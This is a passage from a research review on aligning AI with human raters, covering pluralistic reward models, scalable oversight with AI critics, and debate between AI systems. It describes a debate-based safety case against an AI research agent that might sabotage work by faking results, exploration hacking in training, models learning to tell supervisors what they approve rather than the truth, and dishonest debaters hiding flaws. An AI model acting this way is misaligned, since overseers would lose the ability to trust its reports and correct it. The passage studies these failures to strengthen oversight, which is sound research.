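Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree for reasons missing from the data. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. One version of their method reduced this to 13% when they scored answers by the low end of the predicted range,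 while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

In that test, the hidden disagreement came from different instructions rather than different cultures. On political questions, scoring by the low end may favour bland answers, because it penalises any answer that a sizeable group dislikes.

### Other raters, other rules

Recruiting a wider range of raters should help, since larger and more representative samples of raters in the PRISM simulations mostly chose models that suited people better. But if the developer pools the ratings as before, the answers a 40% minority prefers can still make up 12% of the model's answers.

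Developers can at least keep the minority's ratings in the training data. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every rating, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they used only the majority's rating of each answer. This suggests that dissenting ratings contain useful information, although a less toxic model does not necessarily represent the dissenters better.

A developer could also use a different voting rule. In the example above, a rule that picks the answer that beats each rival one-to-one would choose A instead of B. Kirk and colleagues ranked the PRISM models by imagining someone who moves repeatedly from model to model, usually towards whichever wins more of the two models' direct comparisons. A model's score is the share of time this person spends on it. When they applied the same rule to ratings from Chatbot Arena, GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM. A developer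 who changes the voting rule therefore still needs to choose raters and topics carefully.

If raters scored answers instead of choosing between them, averaging the scores would favour mentioning the Pell Grant. But two people who like an answer equally may give it different scores, such as 80 and 60. Averaging also gives extra influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

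Instead of combining everyone's preferences, a developer can train a separate reward model for each group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using PRISM data. They started with a general reward model and trained it further on one country's ratings. Their method, SCPO, mainly keeps comparisons in which the country's raters disagreed with the general model. It then gives each of these a weight of

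e^(−d/c)

where d is how much higher the general model scored the answer that the raters rejected, and c is a constant. At c = 1, a disagreement of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.61 and a disagreement of 3 gets only 0.05.

The table shows how often each reward model predicted the choices of a country's raters, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Older model (OpenAssistant) | Newer model (Tülu 3) |
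|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.55% | 62.55% |
| Further training on all the country's ratings | 62.12% | 62.86% |
| Best version of SCPO | 63.42% | 63.01% |

Most of the older model's improvement came from using the country's ratings at all, and SCPO added a little more. Neither approach made much difference to the newer model. In a second test, which used the older model and national survey answers, SCPO raised the average match from 83% to 90%. But the researchers tested only four countries, chosen because SCPO had worked best there, and Australia's match fell slightly.

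SCPO's weights are based on the assumption that strong disagreement with the general model is likely to be an error or an extreme view. Such disagreement could also occur on the issues where a community differs most from the majority, and the method would then underweight the preferences it was meant to capture.

### Speaking for a group

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture can hide the minorities within it. Their data were entirely in English, even for Chile and Mexico, and some countries had little more than 20 participants. English-speaking online workers from different countries may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours.

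Dividing raters into smaller categories does not solve the problem, because raters within each category also disagree. Within the political, ethnic and gender groups in Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for conservatives would therefore misrepresent many conservatives. Training could also amplify the majority view, turning a 60–40 split among conservatives into an 88–12 split in the model's answers.

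A cheaper approach is to tell an AI model to rate answers as a member of the group would, but this risks telling people what their group believes. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), AI judges rated texts while following 11 demographic profiles, such as that of a Black woman. The profiles tended to bring the judges' politeness ratings closer to people's, but largely because the judges had started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that group actually differed from the average. On offensiveness, the profiles moved some judges' ratings further from people's.

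### Where a majority can be wrong

Whether a minority's ratings deserve more weight depends on the question. Kirk and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. If 60% of raters thought the capital was Marseille, training that amplified their answer to 88% would make the model worse. A more representative sample or a fairer voting rule would help only if more of the raters knew the answer, so the developer should look it up instead.

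On abortion, the developer cannot look up a right answer and use it to correct the 40%. Methods that judge raters' reliability by their agreement with others could wrongly treat this minority as careless. BA-DPO can assign each rater a separate leaning, but the developer still has to decide what counts as neutral.

Most participants in PRISM agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their opinions varied widely on how important it was for a model to be aligned with their values, and the average rating was 54.

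Raters can also disagree because their needs differ. In the Pell Grant example, rich and poor students were both right about what was useful to them. The chatbot could ask about a student's income before deciding what to mention, so neither group would need to outvote the other.

Many political questions mix fact and value. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a hard question of fact, while whether a state may execute people is a question of value. A rater who picks the better of two essays on the death penalty makes a single choice that covers both. If developers asked for separate ratings, they could check the factual claims against evidence and preserve the disagreement about values. But raters of any politics will need help with the facts if the evidence is too technical for them to assess.

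## Giving raters help from AI

If a rater cannot judge an answer alone, an AI assistant might help by pointing out errors or gathering evidence. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. These methods are based on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argued that judging something is easier than doing it in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but a programmer can usually confirm one quickly if someone points to the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault.

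A completed sudoku illustrates the idea well. Solving the puzzle may take an hour, but anyone can check that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Those 27 checks show whether the solution is correct, however the solver reached it. If an assistant reports two 7s in the fourth row, the rater can confirm it at a glance.

Raters have no such list of checks for finding one subtle flaw in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and a rater who examines each one notices a real flaw 70% of the time but objects to 1% of sound steps. This rater will object to something in 96% of arguments with one flaw and 87% of arguments with none, so an objection is very weak evidence of a flaw. An AI critic can help by directing the rater to a single step. But the rater still has to understand that step, and the argument may be wrong even if the critic finds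 nothing.

Leike accepts that there are exceptions, such as codes, which are easier to write than to break. For harder work, he suggests a chain of assistants. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge, then use it to help judge harder tasks, and so on. He calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core unsolved problem, because people can no longer check its work directly further up the chain.

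### Critics that point out flaws

To test an assistant, researchers need tasks that raters find hard but whose answers the researchers know. Leike recommends planting a flaw in an answer and measuring how often people find it with and without help.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters who saw eight model-written criticisms found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without help. They also made about 50% more criticisms. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra criticisms were not mostly mistakes.

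The help also lowered the average score for summaries written by AI from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, which suggests that raters working alone had been too generous. But even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiments also suggested that models could sometimes detect a bad answer but not explain what was wrong with it.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, explained each one, and rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these ratings using RLHF.

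CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

However, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

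McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing.

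The researchers did not train a new version of ChatGPT on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a more direct test, in which people judged whether programs were correct without being able to run them. Those with a critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

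These doubts persist in newer work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics as imperfect aids because they can invent problems. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and others, who compared several oversight methods and found that all succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

Another way to test an assistant is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts score the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and nonsense. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design,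 with non-experts guiding a model that writes software requirements. Leike points out that sandwiching works only where there are experts to trust.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version run at Anthropic, with answer keys instead of experts. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier, and had five minutes for each long story.

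| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but the study was small. Each group had five people, and the researchers left out the best performer in each because that person had beaten the model without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real raters cannot do. They were sometimes confidently wrong. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was correct 81% of the time.

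Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed that the MMLU result may have arisen because participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. This is weak evidence by itself, because people probably ask more about harder questions.

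A rough calculation shows that copying the model's answers could be enough to explain how well Bowman and colleagues' participants scored with its help. Someone who knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57%, as the participants did on their own. The model also scored 57% when asked for an answer directly. If the person copied the model on every question they didn't know, and it was equally accurate on those, they would score about 76%. The participants scored 75.4% with the model's help.

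If this explanation is right, the gain comes from things people know and the model does not, so it should shrink as models learn more. The explanation does not account for the QuALITY result, since nobody knew the stories in advance. The QuALITY participants often checked the model by asking it for quotations and then looking for them in the text.

### When people trust the assistant

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies using questions where participants would have little knowledge of their own to add. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers.

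In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer.

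The conversations raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no reliable benefit from the arguments.

The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on those questions. They also trusted the model less. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other group. But because the model was usually right, the group that trusted it more gave better probabilities overall.

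Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach may fail with a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people skilfully.

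The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". As before, 75% of GPT-4's answers were correct. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Everyone gave a second estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

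| Help from AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% |
| None (a separate group of 10 people) | 73% |

The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy overall, and slightly reduced it in the first of two waves of participants. The version published in 2026, *Confirmation Bias*, suggests one reason. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

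Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. When some found no evidence against the answer, they took that as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

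Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but people may also have trusted GPT-4 because it is usually right, which is reasonable, and online sources may be misleading on the same questions that misled GPT-4. The group without AI was no more accurate, so seeing GPT-4's answer first did not clearly reduce accuracy overall.

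However, help from AI may have made people's mistakes more alike. In the group without AI, individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 and 6 points in the other two groups. This is only suggestive, because the group without AI had just 10 people, but we would expect it if people in those other groups relied on the same answers. Such shared mistakes would be a systematic error in the ratings.

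The researchers say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to check.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also give raters evidence and leave the decision to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time.

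The AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest. The 280 sentences were about 15% of the total, so the 11-point improvement on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

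The researchers then tested different kinds of help on the sentences left to people. When raters saw the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Of the kinds of help tested, only showing the evidence alone improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

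Combining the AI's verdicts with those of people who had seen the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Part of this improvement may have come from practice, because these ratings came later and some raters had done the task before. In a final round, individual raters without help reached 82.7% on the full set. Seeing the evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

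The researchers used careful human ratings as the correct answers, so the study covers only claims that people can check with enough effort. It is also unclear whether developers use such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

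Developers could instead train the model only on questions that people can judge, and rely on it to generalise to harder ones. This might work if the model already knows how to do the task and needs the ratings only to learn what people want. For example, a model that can write complicated code may also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a related idea at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

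(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

If the three accuracies were 70%, 60% and 80%, the large model would have recovered half the gap.

The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. When a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. But on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, large models usually recovered only about 10%. In his later talk, Leike called this some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models that are better than their raters, though he noted that people differ from small models.

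The result for reward models is also limited because the test used people's preferences as the "correct answers". It therefore could not show whether a model would learn the truth when people were wrong.

The main doubt about the approach is whether a model will learn to give the true answer or the answer its supervisor would approve. Both habits earn the same reward on questions the supervisor judges correctly, so those ratings don't favour either one. When the supervisor is wrong, the ratings favour giving the answer the supervisor would approve.

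Burns and colleagues found signs of both. Large models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers also tried rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, when the large model and its supervisor differed most in size, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help on every task, and it can work only if the model's own predictions are good.

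Large models may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing and so may be good at predicting what a person would wrongly believe. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments could therefore understate the problem. Their large models had also been trained on people's solutions to similar tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out than they would be on questions nobody has solved.

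Longer training can make the copying worse. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the model began to fit the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise finds mathematically that too much training does harm, and that the supervisor's quality limits the result. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers.

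## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An AI critic such as CriticGPT sometimes invents flaws, and a rater who cannot check the work may believe them. One remedy is to let a second AI system answer the criticism and to reward whichever of the two convinces the rater. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way.

Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a mistake pass. They may choose the same answer, and neither is told to defend a false one. Both can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself as Go programs do. After training, users can skip the debate and just read the answer.

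### From 4,096 lines to one

Suppose a judge must decide how much a charity received in donations but has no time to add up all 4,096 lines of its ledger. Debater A says £812,000 and debater B says £803,000.

A has to give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and gives £400,000 and £412,000. The judge checks only that these add up to £812,000. They do, so if the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. B accepts the first and disputes the second. A splits the £412,000 into £190,000 and £222,000, and B disputes the £190,000. Each step halves the number of lines in dispute, so after twelve steps only one is left. A puts line 2,731 at £9,900, B puts it at £900, and the judge looks it up.

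The judge did twelve small additions and read one line. A could not avoid being caught by changing its claims, because its earlier figures committed it to a false subtotal at every level. If A's total had been right, B would have had no false subtotal to challenge.

Irving and colleagues hope that debates in ordinary language can work similarly. In one of their examples, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers beaches or prices. It is good evidence about the arguments left out only if both debaters chose their best arguments.

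The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The assumption holds for the ledger, where B can find the false subtotal by adding up the lines. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of question.

### What the mathematics assumes

They support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They imagine the judge as a computer program, H, instead of a person. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

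By itself, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a sudoku. With an opponent, A can prove its case on a question q if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where 1 means that the judge sides with A. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

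The proof assumes debaters that have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and a judge that applies its rules without error, so Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Real judges may cling to what they already believe, which the next section examines. They may also fail to understand the final step. A dispute over a thousand-page proof could narrow to one inference about "free functors", and a judge who has never met the term would have to check the inference's logic without knowing what the term means. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy.

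"AI safety via debate" reports a toy experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest. The programs could not lie about a pixel's value. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits.

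### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later claimed it had meant whatever suited them. For debates between AI systems, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no access to the later debate.

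Researchers studying debate had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a long argument whose steps are mostly correct. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but an honest opponent who could tell which would be well on the way to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones. In the ledger example, B could calculate every subtotal, but here the honest debater has to guess which range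 contains a factor.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. The honest debater can only pick a step at random, so the liar escapes detection 99.9% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching the flaw, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because some true answers need them. A dishonest debater facing a sound 1,000-step argument can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater would about a flawed one, and the judge will see much the same debate in both cases. In the RSA example, an honest debater might explain why factoring is harder than checking the test, but Barnes and Christiano could find no similar way to tell the two cases apart in their physics debates. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors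 or would still hold if a few steps were wrong.

### Betting on the estimates

One way round the problem is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), this allows an honest debater to win with a realistic amount of computation. But for a large computer program, debaters would have to document how and why every piece works, which would remove the main attraction of debate.

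*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, splits its case into subclaims. The second, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If the prover bet in the right direction, it gains the size of the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses that amount.

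Suppose a prover argues for a false claim using four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, for an average of zero. A prover that knew all four subclaims were true would gain 0.25 every time. Obfuscation therefore doesn't help the prover, because it has to know where the estimator is wrong to gain on average.

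An estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, a 10% doubt about each can be enough to reject it, and the prover gains only 0.1 by correcting one. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

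An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims fails if one in ten is wrong, so ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten subclaims. Detecting the smaller payoff would take more training debates.

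The prover must also have the right answer to every subclaim it uses. If it can find no stable argument, the method rejects its answer even when that answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest sending mathematical proofs, which a single error can ruin, to an automatic proof checker. Debate would then handle questions where evidence accumulates, such as many in empirical science. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

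The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers. Developers could not use that method and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. In the proof, the estimator's computation also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time. In an early version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects this error.

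### What a safety case would still have to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research for a company in an offline data centre and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The company has trained the agent to win debates in which giving correct answers is supposed to be the best strategy.

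The argument works only if the agent has learned that strategy. A model might avoid trying certain good moves in training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for ruling this out but say nobody knows how to do it reliably. They also assume a debate method that defeats obfuscated arguments. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, but left blank the space for evidence on whether real questions are stable enough for it.

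People must also judge the final, narrow questions well. Random mistakes would average out over training, but mistakes that judges share would not. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case. The company would also have to keep training the agent while using it, so that its error rate does not rise on new kinds of work.

Finally, a few errors must not be enough to cause a disaster. For example, suppose sabotage requires 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it. With an error rate of 1%, the agent would take about ten bad actions, too few to succeed. The argument fails if a single action can do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

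### Debates about stories

Most experiments have been much simpler than the theory, with short debates that never narrow a dispute through many levels. Several used QuALITY, the long-story reading test described earlier, and gave the judge two possible answers. None of the studies in this section trained debaters by reinforcement learning, a method covered in a later section.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any quotations or arguments they were given. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments gave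 no further benefit.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals to the team's earlier setup, in which the two arguments did not respond to each other. This time the judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32 freelancers and had five minutes for each judgement. They answered correctly 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

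Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and others (2023). The human debaters had read the story, but the judges saw only the parts of it that the debaters quoted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and others (2024), kept this arrangement but used AI debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and others (2024), used AI models as both debaters and judges. It also added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem.

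| Study | Judges | What the judges could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 online workers | Story for 90 seconds | Quotations helped, arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 freelancers | Story for up to five minutes | 72.2% with debate, 74.8% without |
| Michael and others | People | Only the debaters' quotations | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
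| Khan and others | AI models and people | Only the debaters' quotations | AI models 76% with debate, 48% without; people 88% and 60% |
| Kenton and others | AI models | Whole problem, except on the reading tasks | Debate beat consultancy, but did not reliably beat answering unaided when nothing was hidden |

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. The experimenters assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in Michael's consultancies went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Consultancy is therefore fairly easy to beat, and Kenton's comparison with an unaided judge is a harder test.

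The clearest gains came where debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the same pattern in their review of earlier work. Without debate, Khan's judges had little information, so almost any accurate quotation would have helped them. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges already had the quotations, and the arguments did not help them further. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study in the previous section was consistent with this pattern.

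Debate can therefore help find evidence, which would be useful to a rater who has three minutes for a long story. It is less clear that debate helps a rater who has read everything and still cannot follow it, like the one with the attempted proof.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested that harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. In the debates, a critic using the same model as the proposer also said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge saw the problem and the solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

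Consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in the earlier studies, because no AI system had to defend an answer it had not chosen. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

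| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
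| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two they were about equally good. The judges in those two pairs also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

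Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including in the two pairs where debate had no effect. That advantage is not enough to make debate useful, because a critic does not help a judge that can check solutions equally well.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding an incorrect solution teaches the model to repeat it. But nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single independent criticism, much like CriticGPT's, would have worked almost as well as a debate.

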